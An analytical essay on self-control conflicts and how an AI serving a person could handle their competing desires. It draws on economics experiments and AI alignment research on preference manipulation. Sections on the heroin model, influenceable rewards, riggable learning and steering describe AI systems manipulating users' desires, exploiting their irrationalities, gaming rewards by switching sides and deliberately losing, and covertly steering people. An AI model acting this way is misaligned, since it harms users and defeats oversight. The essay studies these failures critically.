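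In 1978 the economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of conflict as a contest between two selves, and called the study of it egonomics. A "straight" self wants to keep to a diet or give up smoking, and regrets it when a "wayward" self gives in. Schelling suggested ways for people to manage themselves. A smoker could throw the cigarettes away in advance, adopt a rule without exceptions, such as never smoking at home, or wait before lighting up. They could also make a deal with themselves, such as one cigarette after dinner in return for none at work. The household AI's locked box imposes a delay, and removing the cigarettes is a commitment made in advance.

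Anyone who calls one of a person's selves "straight" and the other "wayward" has already favored the first. Experiments can test the narrower questions of whether people's choices reverse in a predictable direction and whether people will accept a restriction to prevent the reversal.

### Choosing a snack a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of various workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive in a week's time, either fruit or something unhealthy such as a chocolate bar or crisps. A week later the experimenters came back and let people choose freely from the full selection. About 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit now took an unhealthy snack, while only about five of the 101 who had chosen an unhealthy snack switched to fruit.

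If people had changed their minds at random, they would have switched in each direction about equally often. Read and van Leeuwen explain the pattern by present bias. In their example, people count all later benefits at half their value. Fruit is worth 25 when eaten and 200 afterwards, while chocolate is worth 100 at both times. A person therefore prefers fruit when choosing in advance (112.5 to 100) but chocolate when about to eat (150 to 125).

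| When the person chooses | Fruit | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 25 + ½ × 200 = 125 | 100 + ½ × 100 = **150** |
| In advance | ½ × (25 + 200) = **112.5** | ½ × (100 + 100) = 100 |

The person's opinion of the snacks is the same in both rows. Moving the choice earlier is enough to reverse the ranking.

Advance choices also depended on how hungry people were when they made them, so they are not necessarily the considered ones. The experimenters approached some people just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, and promised to deliver the snack at one of those two times. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack in advance.

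| | Snack due after lunch | Snack due late in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Chose after lunch | 26% | 56% |
| Chose late in the afternoon | 44% | 78% |

People who chose late in the afternoon were about 20 percentage points more likely to pick something unhealthy to eat the following week, although their hunger that day would not affect what they wanted then. Similarly, a smoker might plan next week's shopping differently before and after a cigarette.

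People who were equally hungry both times still chose fruit more often for next week than for today, even though they could tell exactly how much the chocolate appealed to them. Read and van Leeuwen therefore reject the explanation that these people were simply bad at predicting their future appetite, and compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, demanding self-control of their future selves but not of their present ones.

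That is some evidence that people side with their desire for health, though doing so a week ahead requires no immediate sacrifice. The experimenters also didn't ask people which of their two choices they approved of. Many people felt they should take the snack they had originally chosen, until the experimenters reminded them that they could have any of the snacks. They may have endorsed their earlier choice or just been polite.

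### Locking money away

Commitment devices provide better evidence, because the person gives something up to avoid acting on a later desire. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, reports a trial they began in 2003 with a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 of its clients a new savings account that paid the same interest as an ordinary one but did not allow withdrawals until a date or a total that the client had set. Someone who expected to make the same decisions later would gain nothing from this restriction, but 202 clients, or 28 per cent, opened an account.

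The clients had earlier answered hypothetical questions about waiting for money. Women who were impatient when the choice was about this month but patient when it was six months away were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, which fits the idea that they foresaw their own impatience. The result is fairly weak, since chance alone would produce a difference this large more than one time in twenty. For men the difference was under 5 points.

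After a year, clients offered the account had increased their savings by 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more than a control group had. This difference equalled 81 per cent of their initial savings, but the estimate was imprecise. The increase was also not clearly larger than that in a third group, whom bank staff had only visited and encouraged to save. The result was firmer on a measure less sensitive to a few large savers. Clients offered the account were about 6 percentage points more likely than those in the third group to raise their savings by more than a fifth.

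Clients' choices when the restriction ended are better evidence of whether they endorsed it. Within the year, 110 accounts reached the date their owners had set, and the owners of 109 chose to lock the money up again. By then they knew what the restriction was like, and they were free to leave. However, half of all the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, so many of these renewals probably locked up very little money.

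Some clients may have opened the account to protect money from relatives rather than from themselves. Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were, if anything, less likely than single women to open one, which counts against the explanation that women were keeping money from their husbands. But most single women in the region live with their extended families, who might also ask for money. If clients were protecting money from relatives, their decision to open an account tells us little about conflicts among a person's own desires.

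### Smokers who signed up and failed

The same bank later offered smokers a contract that Giné, Karlan and Zinman designed and tested in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers paid their own money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. The average client deposited about 550 pesos, roughly what they would normally have spent on cigarettes in those six months.

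| Smokers offered the contract | 781 |
|---|---|
| Wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives | about 566 |
| Wanted to stop now | about 139 |
| Signed the contract | 83 |
| Passed the test at six months | about 28 |

Nearly three-quarters of these smokers wanted to stop some day, but fewer than a fifth wanted to stop now. An AI that asked whether they wanted to stop some day would record that most of them disowned the habit, but it would record the opposite if it asked about today. Both answers could be sincere, just as people could sincerely want fruit next week and chocolate today.

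The contract did help. Giné and colleagues gave a surprise test after a year, when nobody still had money at stake. Only about 9 to 15 per cent of the control group passed. Smokers who had been offered the contract, including the large majority who turned it down, were about 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to pass.

The 698 smokers who refused may have had reasons other than the craving. A smoker who badly wanted to quit but put their chances at one in three would expect to lose two-thirds of the deposit on average, and could sensibly decline. Others may have believed they could stop without help. About 12 per cent of smokers signed when the bank offered to collect the deposits each week, compared with 4 per cent when they had to take the money to a branch, and the collection service probably didn't change anyone's opinion of smoking. A far larger share of people accepted a restriction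 on their coursework in an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, cited by Giné and colleagues, in which 37 of 51 business students imposed binding deadlines on themselves.

Two-thirds of the smokers who signed the contract failed. They may have been overconfident, or they may have known the odds and wanted to make a serious attempt. Their deposits suggest that many gave up early. Smokers who passed made about 21 deposits on average, while those who failed made about seven. Only about one in ten of those who failed were still making deposits halfway through the contract. They could stop because the contract required only the first 50 pesos. A smoker who signs in March and stops paying in April has made two conflicting choices about the commitment itself, and they conflict as much as the choices at breakfast and at ten.

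People who fail to keep a commitment contract can end up worse off than if they had never been offered one. In *When Commitment Fails*, John studies another savings account in the Philippines, where clients chose their own penalty for missing a payment. He argues that commitment helps people who fully understand their self-control problem but may harm those who only partly understand it. In a hypothetical case, a smoker who sincerely wants to abstain expects the evening's craving to be worth £5 to them, so they set a penalty of £6 for smoking. If the craving turns out to be worth £10, they smoke anyway and pay the £6 as well.

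### People who also commit to the opposite

An experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people challenges the view that commitment is a sign of true preference. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered people contracts to go to the gym more often and contracts to go less often. The contracts restricted or penalised later choices and had no financial upside. Many people took contracts for more visits and exercised more as a result, but about half of them also took a contract for fewer visits.

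Few people can want to overcome both a weakness for staying at home and a weakness for exercise. Some of those who accepted both contracts were probably agreeing to whatever the experimenters proposed, or had no clear idea of what the contracts were worth to them. Carrera and colleagues conclude that noisy valuation and incorrect beliefs both influenced who signed. Some people may still have wanted restraint, since the other half accepted only the contract for more visits, but a signature alone is weak evidence that someone did.

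Two further results support this. People who took the contracts were hardly more likely than others to be inconsistent over time, or to believe they were. And when the experimenters made people more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell, whereas on a simple account of commitment it should have risen. Perhaps these people realised that they would miss the target and lose money. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts left people worse off on balance, and that a plain subsidy for each visit would have produced the same change in behaviour more efficiently.

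How a commitment is offered affects how much of it people choose. *Nudges in Exercise Commitment Contracts* describes a trial with more than 4,000 people who were already seeking an exercise contract. The organisers nudged some towards 20-week contracts and others towards eight-week ones. Those nudged towards 20 weeks chose longer contracts and were more likely to meet their goals, though the study also shows that a nudge can have these effects and still reduce a person's utility. A household AI that suggested locking the cigarettes away for a month would probably get more commitment from the smoker than one that suggested a week, but neither suggestion would show how much commitment the smoker wanted.

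An AI could avoid some of these errors by copying the gym experiment. It could offer to keep the house free of cigarettes for a month, and also offer to keep the cupboard stocked with them for a month, whatever the smoker says later. Accepting the first offer reveals something about the smoker's desires if they are appalled by the second, but if they accept both, it mainly shows that they tend to accept offers.

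### Revising a choice or the rule it breaks

Commitment experiments rarely show people both sides of their inconsistency and ask which one they want to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this for choices between lotteries. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of rational choice, including transitivity and independence. For each rule, people decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose themselves, and their decision could affect their earnings. People accepted each rule about 85 per cent of the time. To check that they weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. For example, the opposite of transitivity says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C over A. People accepted these opposite rules only about 10 per cent of the time.

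The same people then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had found likely to lead people to break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each rule they had both accepted and broken, next to the choices that broke it. People could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

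| Rule people had accepted and broken | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules (468 violations) | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity (41) | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence (96) | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| The opposite rules (124) | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict between one of their choices and one of the six rules, they usually kept the rule and treated the choice as the mistake. With the opposite rules, they more often dropped the rule. This supports the endorsement view because it suggests that people can consider an inconsistency and reject one side of it, rather than simply siding with whichever rule they are shown.

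But over a third of the conflicts remained even when people could see both sides and change either one. Some of these may not have been considered refusals to rank the options. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay a dollar to make their own choice, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last, an increase that looks like fatigue.

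An online version with 500 people, which tested only independence, gave weaker evidence of endorsement. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of violations and dropped the rule in 24 per cent. For those who had accepted the opposite of independence, the figures were 31 and 22 per cent, so people changed their choices to fit a senseless rule as readily as a sensible one. People with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to bring their choices into line with independence as to drop it, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. If careful reflection led people to endorse independence, one would expect the reverse. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants may have paid less attention, but a household AI would also deal with people who are busy with something else.

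Little other research has tested how stable this kind of endorsement is. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), by Fabian Herweg, Svenja Hippel and colleagues, counts only a handful of experiments on whether people regard their violations of a rule as mistakes. It also points out that the existing methods all involve some "education" or "preaching", so people may endorse a rule partly because someone has just explained it to them. The economist Simon Varaine has replicated Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, focusing on how the results differ between rules.

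The smoker's case also differs from these experiments in timing. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects accepted the rules, chose the lotteries and revised their decisions within about an hour, and nothing suggests that their desires changed in that time. An AI could show the smoker the instructions they gave at breakfast and at ten in the evening and ask which to cancel, but the answer may depend on when it asks. If the smoker cancels the evening instruction when asked in the morning and the morning instruction when asked in the evening, the revisions are as inconsistent as the original instructions.

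### Whether the long-term desire is the person's own

The experiments on snacks and commitment give good evidence that people's choices reverse in predictable directions, and that a minority will make real sacrifices to prevent it. Defenders of endorsement often also say that the long-term desire is the person's own and the short-term one merely interferes. For some people that is reasonable. If a smoker asks for the cigarettes to stay locked away while the craving is at its worst, and asks again when the arrangement comes up for renewal, the AI has the smoker's approval in both states and can follow it with some confidence. The savers who locked up their money a second time came closest to giving this kind of approval, although nobody checked what they wanted when they were most tempted to spend it.

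The claim is harder to support for everyone else because, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies, choices alone can't show whether the extra weight on the present is a mistake. A researcher who assumes it is a mistake will count both periods equally, get 225 from the fruit and 200 from the chocolate, and side with the fruit.

People probably commit themselves to abstain far more often than to indulge, as defenders can point out, but this may have little to do with which desire has more authority. A craving is strongest at the moment when the person acts, so they don't need to commit to it beforehand. The wish for health is often weakest then, so the person can follow it only by arranging things in advance. Commitments would therefore mostly favour long-term desires even if people approved of both kinds equally.

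Cravings sometimes lead people to plan ahead. A smoker who hides a packet of cigarettes behind the books before the AI clears the cupboard is also restricting what can happen later, in this case to make sure they can still smoke. An experimenter who offered only contracts to quit would never record this kind of planning.

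## What an AI would do if it could change the desires themselves

So far the household AI has only decided what to put in the cupboard. A more capable AI could also change the smoker's desires, for example by choosing what the smoker reads about smoking. With equal weights on the craving and the wish for health, the best the AI could do was lock the cigarettes in the box, which scored 0.55. If it erased the craving and gave all the weight to health, an empty cupboard would score 1, and so would a stocked cupboard if it erased the wish for health instead. Both changes score higher than the box and equally well, so a maximiser would make whichever was easier.

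This depends on what happens to a desire's share of the weight when the desire is removed. If that share disappeared too, no action could score more than 0.5 after either change, and the AI would leave both desires alone. A designer could easily choose a rule for this without noticing that it mattered.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The AI's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her worries and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though the outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

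The change itself may be unpleasant, but an AI that plans far enough ahead will make it anyway. Suppose changing the smoker causes distress that subtracts 20 points once, then raises the score from 0.55 to 1 every evening. By the 45th evening, the total gain exceeds the loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from the first to the second. An AI that adds up satisfaction moment by moment will make the change if average satisfaction afterward would exceed the best average possible without it and the AI's planning horizon is long enough.

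### The heroin model

In Armstrong's model, an AI changes what someone wants while treating that person's preferences as a fixed fact about the world. The AI can either force heroin on the person or not. The person then does one of five things, from strongly seeking out heroin to strongly avoiding it. These actions hardly matter in themselves, but the AI uses them as evidence of what the person wants.

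The AI considers simple preferences, such as mildly wanting to avoid heroin, and compound ones that depend on whether the AI forces the drug on the person. Four of the 25 possibilities are enough to follow the argument.

| What the person might want | Value of forcing heroin | Value of not forcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly wants heroin | 2 | −2 |
| Mildly wants to avoid it | −1 | 1 |
| Strongly wants to avoid it | −2 | 2 |
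| Strongly wants it if forced to take it, otherwise mildly wants to avoid it | 2 | 1 |

At first the AI assigns a 45 per cent probability to each of the two simple preferences for avoiding heroin. It is therefore at least 90 per cent sure that heroin is bad for this person, so it does not force the drug on them.

Then the AI learns that if it forces heroin on the person, they will desperately seek out more, and if it doesn't, they will take moderate steps to avoid it. The AI also assumes that people act rationally on their preferences. Only the preference in the last row fits both reactions, so the AI becomes certain of it. Forcing heroin is now worth 2 and not forcing it is worth 1, so the AI forces the drug on them.

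The AI's mistake is to assume that the person is rational. On a more sensible account, the injection overwrites what the person wanted. Anyone would seek more heroin afterwards, whatever they had wanted before, so this behaviour isn't evidence of their original preference. But the AI can't discover its mistake by watching the person, because its own account predicts the same behaviour. It treated this person worse because it had learned to predict people better. It also doesn't think it has manipulated anyone, because it believes the person had this compound preference all along.

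*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) reports a related danger in a simulated video recommender. Each day the system picks one of 1,000 videos and tries to get a user to watch it to the end. The better the video matches the user's preferences and irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers, the more likely they are to finish it, but they benefit only from the match with their preferences.

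In the simulation, a video recommender that knew both users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77 per cent of videos, but left them worse off, at about −2.4 on a scale where doing something else scores 0. A system that always picked the video the user would most enjoy got them to finish only 46 per cent but scored about +3. Telling the recommender only about preferences helped at first, but it learned users' irrationalities by observing what they watched, and its choices became steadily more harmful. The exact figures mean little because the simulation assumes that irrationalities affect viewing as much as preferences do. Still, it suggests that hiding people's weaknesses from an AI won't protect them for long if the AI can learn from their behaviour.

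### What behaviour can't compare

The heroin model relies on the numbers 2 and 1, and a commenter objected that no behaviour could establish them, because the person never chooses whether the AI forces the drug. Subtracting 1,000 from the value of everything that happens after an injection would not change how a rational person behaves once injected. The AI could therefore learn either version of the preference, depending on its initial assumptions, and with the subtracted version it would never force heroin on anyone.

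The commenter added that behaviour could settle the comparison if the person could affect whether some event occurs, and that event always accompanied the injection. Trying to cause the event would show that they expect to be better off with it, and trying to prevent it would show the opposite. If they do neither, the AI should treat the two conditions as about equally good, which gives it no reason to prefer injecting them.

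Armstrong agreed that the two branches need a common scale. He explained that in his original version the AI measures reward by the strength of the person's later behaviour, so a desperate search for heroin counts as evidence of a large benefit. The commenter asked why the search shouldn't instead count as evidence that being without heroin has become terrible. Another reader imagined a drug that only cures its own withdrawal symptoms, so that taking it once brings no benefit but gives the person good reason to want more.

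The objection seems right about the numbers. It shows that an AI needn't conclude from this evidence that it should force heroin on someone, but the AI still needs a source for the comparison. A smoker who clears out the cupboard in advance provides one, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, though it comes from the self who clears it out. Someone whom an AI injects without warning has no chance to provide one.

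The two also disagreed about what the AI was doing. The commenter said it was making the person seek rewards, not making their preferences easy to satisfy, since an addict might want twice as much heroin as the AI can provide. Armstrong saw heroin as only a first step. Once the person was addicted, the AI could offer them more heroin if they said their true goal was whatever it suggested. An AI that assumed people were rational would take this as evidence that they had that goal.

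### When an act overrides a preference

In a second version, Armstrong used the planner and reward function from his work with Mindermann to define when an AI overrides someone's preferences. The AI can secretly inject a person with heroin. The person chooses more heroin after an injection and a feast without one. Heroin scores 1 for pleasure and the feast scores 1/3. But if enjoyment means pleasure that people would generally regard as genuine, the feast scores 1/2 for enjoyment and heroin scores 0.

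Three accounts fit the person's behaviour. The person may be rational, and care about pleasure after an injection and about enjoyment at other times. They may have the same goals, but the injection forces them to choose heroin regardless. Or they may care only about enjoyment, and the injection forces them to act against that goal.

Armstrong measures how far an act overrides someone's goals by what they lose afterwards. He takes the best result they could have achieved after the act, by the standard of their own goals, and subtracts the result they actually get.

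| Account of the person | Value if injected | Value if not | Loss after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with goals that depend on the injection | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Drug dictates the choice, with the same goals | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Drug dictates the choice, cares only about enjoyment | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The injection overrides the person's goals only on the third account, because they chose heroin when they could have had the feast. On the other two accounts, an AI serving the person would give them the injection.

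The second account is awkward because the drug dictates the choice, but it happens to be the right choice, so the person loses nothing. Armstrong suggests a related test that catches this case by checking whether the person's behaviour after the act still depends on their goals. A merely incompetent person acts differently when they want different things, however badly they do it, while someone whose goals the AI has overridden acts the same whatever they are supposed to want.

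Neither test can show which account is true. One could even describe people as loving heroin and acting irrationally whenever nobody injects them with it. The measure of loss also counts every ordinary mistake that an AI allows. If a smoker values health but smokes out of habit and the AI doesn't intervene, the smoker has fallen short of their goals, and the AI can reduce that loss by pushing them harder. Armstrong accepts that the measure doesn't clearly separate leaving people's goals alone from making sure they achieve them.

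### A person who always wants one more year

The problem can arise without a drug. Armstrong imagines a person made of two subagents. One takes a long view and doesn't want the person to live past 100. The other always wants to survive the coming year. The person also has a meta-preference that the two should eventually agree.

The AI predicts that the person will never resolve the conflict if left alone. They will go on believing that they shouldn't live another hundred years, and will never want to die this year. But the AI can prompt them to think about the conflict in either of two ways. One leads them to give up the wish not to live another hundred years. The other eventually leads them to lose the wish to survive the current year, so they die within the century, as the first subagent wanted.

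| What the AI does | Limit of a century | Another year | Wish for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Frustrated, if medicine keeps the person alive | Satisfied each year | Frustrated |
| Prompts the first kind of reflection | Gone | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Prompts the second kind of reflection | Satisfied | Gone | Satisfied |

Armstrong assumes that the AI already knows how the person will behave in each case, so more data would not help it choose. The meta-preference is for agreement, but it doesn't specify the terms. Asking the person wouldn't help much either, since the way the AI phrases the question may determine which kind of reflection the person begins.

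A rule against irreversible changes seems a sensible precaution, and it would exclude the path that ends in death. But it would also settle the conflict in favor of the subagent that, every year, wants to live another year.

Armstrong gives a more ordinary example based on the philosopher Peter Singer's argument about a drowning child. Someone wants to save a child drowning in front of them, doesn't want to send money to distant people dying of malaria, and wants distance not to affect their moral choices. The person may give up either their reluctance to send money or their principle about distance, depending on how the AI presents the conflict, and the AI needn't go beyond the ways people normally reason to bring this about.

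Facts can settle some inner conflicts. In another of Armstrong's cases, a traveller likes the view from balconies and overrules an instinctive fear of falling. The fear grows stronger at sunset and when there is a smell of rotting wood too faint to notice consciously. An AI that removed the fear because the traveller always overruled it would also remove a useful warning. An AI that knew that rot makes a balcony dangerous and sunset doesn't could keep the part of the fear that responds to rot and discount the rest. This would work because both sides of the traveller want to avoid a fall, whereas the two subagents in the longevity case share no such aim.

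### Removing the reason to interfere

An AI that learns its goal while pursuing it may have a reason to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such an AI to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The child gets a reward of 10 for pursuing banking and 1 for pursuing medicine. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

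If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, the child can't improve the odds by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. An AI can still exploit an unriggable process. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether the AI plays white or black, and it is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The probability that it will be rewarded for a white victory is one half whether or not it switches, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the AI switches and then plays to lose.

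They therefore propose a stricter condition, that the goal should depend only on facts about the environment that the AI's actions can't alter. In the career example, this holds if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one reveals an answer that was already settled. They also describe how counterfactuals can make any learning process meet this condition. For example, a household AI might base its goal on what the smoker would have said if the AI had never spoken to them.

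This removes the AI's reason to coax the smoker into giving convenient answers. It does not prevent the error in the heroin model, where the AI already treated the person's preferences as a settled fact. No rule about influence can correct that error, because it lay in how the AI connected the preferences to the person's behaviour.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes a more direct approach. Designers mark part of the world, such as a person's preferences, as delicate, and the AI's objective gives it no credit for results achieved by changing that part. In a simple test, a person blocks a short path. An ordinary agent pushes them into a river and walks through, while an agent with the new objective takes the long way round. In the smoker's case, the AI would get no credit for scoring better later by soothing their fears about cancer. It might still change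 their desires by accident, because the method removes the incentive to change them but does not forbid it.

### Which self should judge

An AI with no incentive to change people will still change them, if only by being useful, so it needs a way to judge the results. Carroll and colleagues treat everything that affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and moods, as a state that the AI can alter. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best by the standards of every state the person could reach.

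In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. If each theory is scored by the desires Bob has when he sees it, three theories add up to +100, so the AI converts him. If they are all scored by his final desires, one theory is enough to make converting him worthwhile. If they are all scored by his original desires, the AI shows him none.

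The last answer seems right only for some starting points. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him back if he later happens to abandon those beliefs. Similarly, an AI that fixed on the preferences of a contented 20-year-old smoker would still buy them cigarettes at 50, however much they had come to regret smoking.

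Even if an AI serves only the desires of a person's earlier self, the person may still change. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still serves his earlier self.

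They compare eight rules in all.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are at each step | Rewards changes that make the person easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person at the end | Rewards any change that the changed person approves of |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can block later changes of mind |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people change for the better |
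| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person at each step, with no planning ahead | Can still reward quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

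Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, comes closest to letting both selves judge. The AI may follow a plan only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among those plans, it picks one that can't be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. This is much like leaving desires unranked unless they agree, except that the AI also considers desires the person doesn't have yet.

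For the smoker, ParetoUD would probably rule out emptying the cupboard, because a version of them who loved smoking would prefer to have no AI. It might allow the AI to keep nicotine patches in a drawer. Carroll and colleagues admit that the rule can be too cautious to be useful. They suggest that if it permits only inaction, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

The right rule also depends on things the formal description leaves out. Suppose a child hates the first month of piano lessons and then loves playing. This story could have the same numbers as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the lessons. A reader of Armstrong's heroin model made a similar point by replacing the heroin with a sock. If an AI gave someone a sock and they then went looking for another, the model would be the same, but nobody would mind. So whether a change is acceptable seems to depend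 on how it happens, what the new desire is, and who approves of it.

### Judging how the change happens

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, focus mainly on how preferences change. They argue that people form preferences partly through interaction, so an AI that deals with someone for years will inevitably shape what they want. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being within limits on how it affects these layers.

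Their first limit concerns inner coherence. At each time t, a measure D(t) records how strongly the layers disagree about what to do. The AI adds these up over the whole period and must keep the total within a tolerance ε:

D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + … ≤ ε

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later conflict less weight. Kanwal and Tran suggest several ways to measure disagreement, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities that two layers would give to each action. Measured in bits, the divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the layers would never choose the same action. The smoker's craving belongs to the short-term wants, and the wish for health could belong to the values.

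| Smoker's state | Chance of smoking if the craving decided | Chance if the wish for health decided | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| Craving has partly faded | 50% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Craving now matches the wish for health | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Wish for health now matches the craving | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The last two rows get the same perfect score, so the measure has the same gap as the meta-preference in the longevity case. Kanwal and Tran do favour a direction in their examples. If someone works long hours to support their family and the hours harm the family, Kanwal and Tran suggest revising the goal about work to serve the deeper commitment. That is reasonable, but it comes from the view that higher layers have more authority, which the formula doesn't include.

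The limit could also lead an AI to intervene. Kanwal and Tran describe the tolerance as the amount of conflict that the system may cause, but the sum counts all conflict, including any that existed before the AI acted. Without discounting, a smoker whom the AI left alone would accumulate about 16 points of conflict in 30 evenings. If the tolerance were 10, the AI would have to reduce the conflict, and it could do so by changing either desire.

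Four further limits are meant to prevent abuses like this. Reflective endorsement requires that the person approve of the whole course of events when they look back from the end. That stops an AI from doing things people will regret, but it doesn't protect them if the AI has changed the person who looks back. Epistemic integrity forbids the AI from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This would stop it from telling the smoker that cigarettes are harmless, but perhaps not from choosing which true things to mention.

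An empowerment rule requires the AI to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. This would be a strong reason against the fatal kind of reflection in the longevity case.

The remaining limit, bounded influence, compares the person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no AI. It caps both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. This would prevent a sudden conversion in either direction. But if the AI helped the smoker's craving to fade for good, the gap would remain every evening afterwards, and the sum would exceed any fixed cap if the period were long enough. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works for limiting manipulation but not for cases such as addiction, where respecting a person's agency may require intervention.

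*Constructive Alignment* also criticises ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often. Its own approach can avoid that, but only because it leaves others to choose the layers, measures, tolerances and baseline. The paper acknowledges this and describes each choice as partly a moral commitment. At this stage, its approach is better as a list of questions to ask about an AI's influence than as a rule an AI could follow.

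### Steering people towards their own utility function

In his research agenda, Armstrong tried to keep the AI from influencing a person while it learns their desires and builds a utility function from them. He was less strict about influence afterwards. He expected people to resist being told what they value, so he suggested that the AI might subtly steer them towards the function, provided it seemed safe enough.

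Armstrong thinks several versions of the function would be acceptable. If the AI has settled on the locked box and the smoker objects only because a machine suggested it, a little persuasion might avoid a pointless quarrel. He also expects the person's other preferences to prevent the AI from forcibly changing their desires, since most people would hate that and the function is supposed to take this into account.

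But the smoker's objection might instead be a sign that the AI has made a mistake, such as confusing a craving with a value, and it may be the only warning anyone gets. If the AI changes people's desires until they agree with it, they will accept a bad utility function as well as a good one, so their agreement is no longer evidence that the function is right. The plan therefore depends on knowing beforehand that the function is safe, but Armstrong had found no correct utility function to check it against.

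A reader of the agenda proposed letting people object and change the function when they want to. They might learn that being capricious with their AI doesn't serve them well. If they found out that the AI had been manipulating them, they would probably rebel more and trust it less. Letting people make changes seems the better policy for a household AI, where a mistaken change to the function causes a few bad evenings. That policy is harder to defend for an AI powerful enough that one impulsive revision could do permanent damage, though a delay before revisions took effect would reduce that risk without deception.

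Some smokers wish they didn't have the craving and would welcome an AI's help in making it fade, with patches, reminders and a smaller supply each week. Under a strict ban on changing desires, the AI would have to refuse. If it helps openly, the smoker can see what it is doing and call it off at ten at night if the craving makes them want to. The AI would then have to decide whether to obey, but the smoker could at least tell it at breakfast what to do in that case.

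## What happens when existing systems serve one desire over another

The household AI is imaginary, but companies already run systems that serve some of a person's desires over others. Social media feeds pick posts by predicting what someone will click on, watch or reply to. Chat assistants learn partly from the ratings people give their answers. Someone scrolling at two in the morning may watch one more video, say in a survey that they want fewer videos like it, and wish the next day that they had gone to bed. A company could train its feed on any of these responses, and each might produce a different feed.

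Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the problem would remain even if a platform cared only about its users' happiness and not about advertising revenue, which critics often blame because a platform can earn more when people stay longer. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The host can't tell from watching the guest eat whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

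### A user with two decision-makers

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user sees a stream of items, and an impulsive part of the user reacts to each one first. If the item appeals to that part, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. This happens with probability p, which they call the content's moreishness. Otherwise, a reflective part decides whether to stay. The reflective part also decides whether to open the app, and it knows that the impulsive part will sometimes keep the user there too long.

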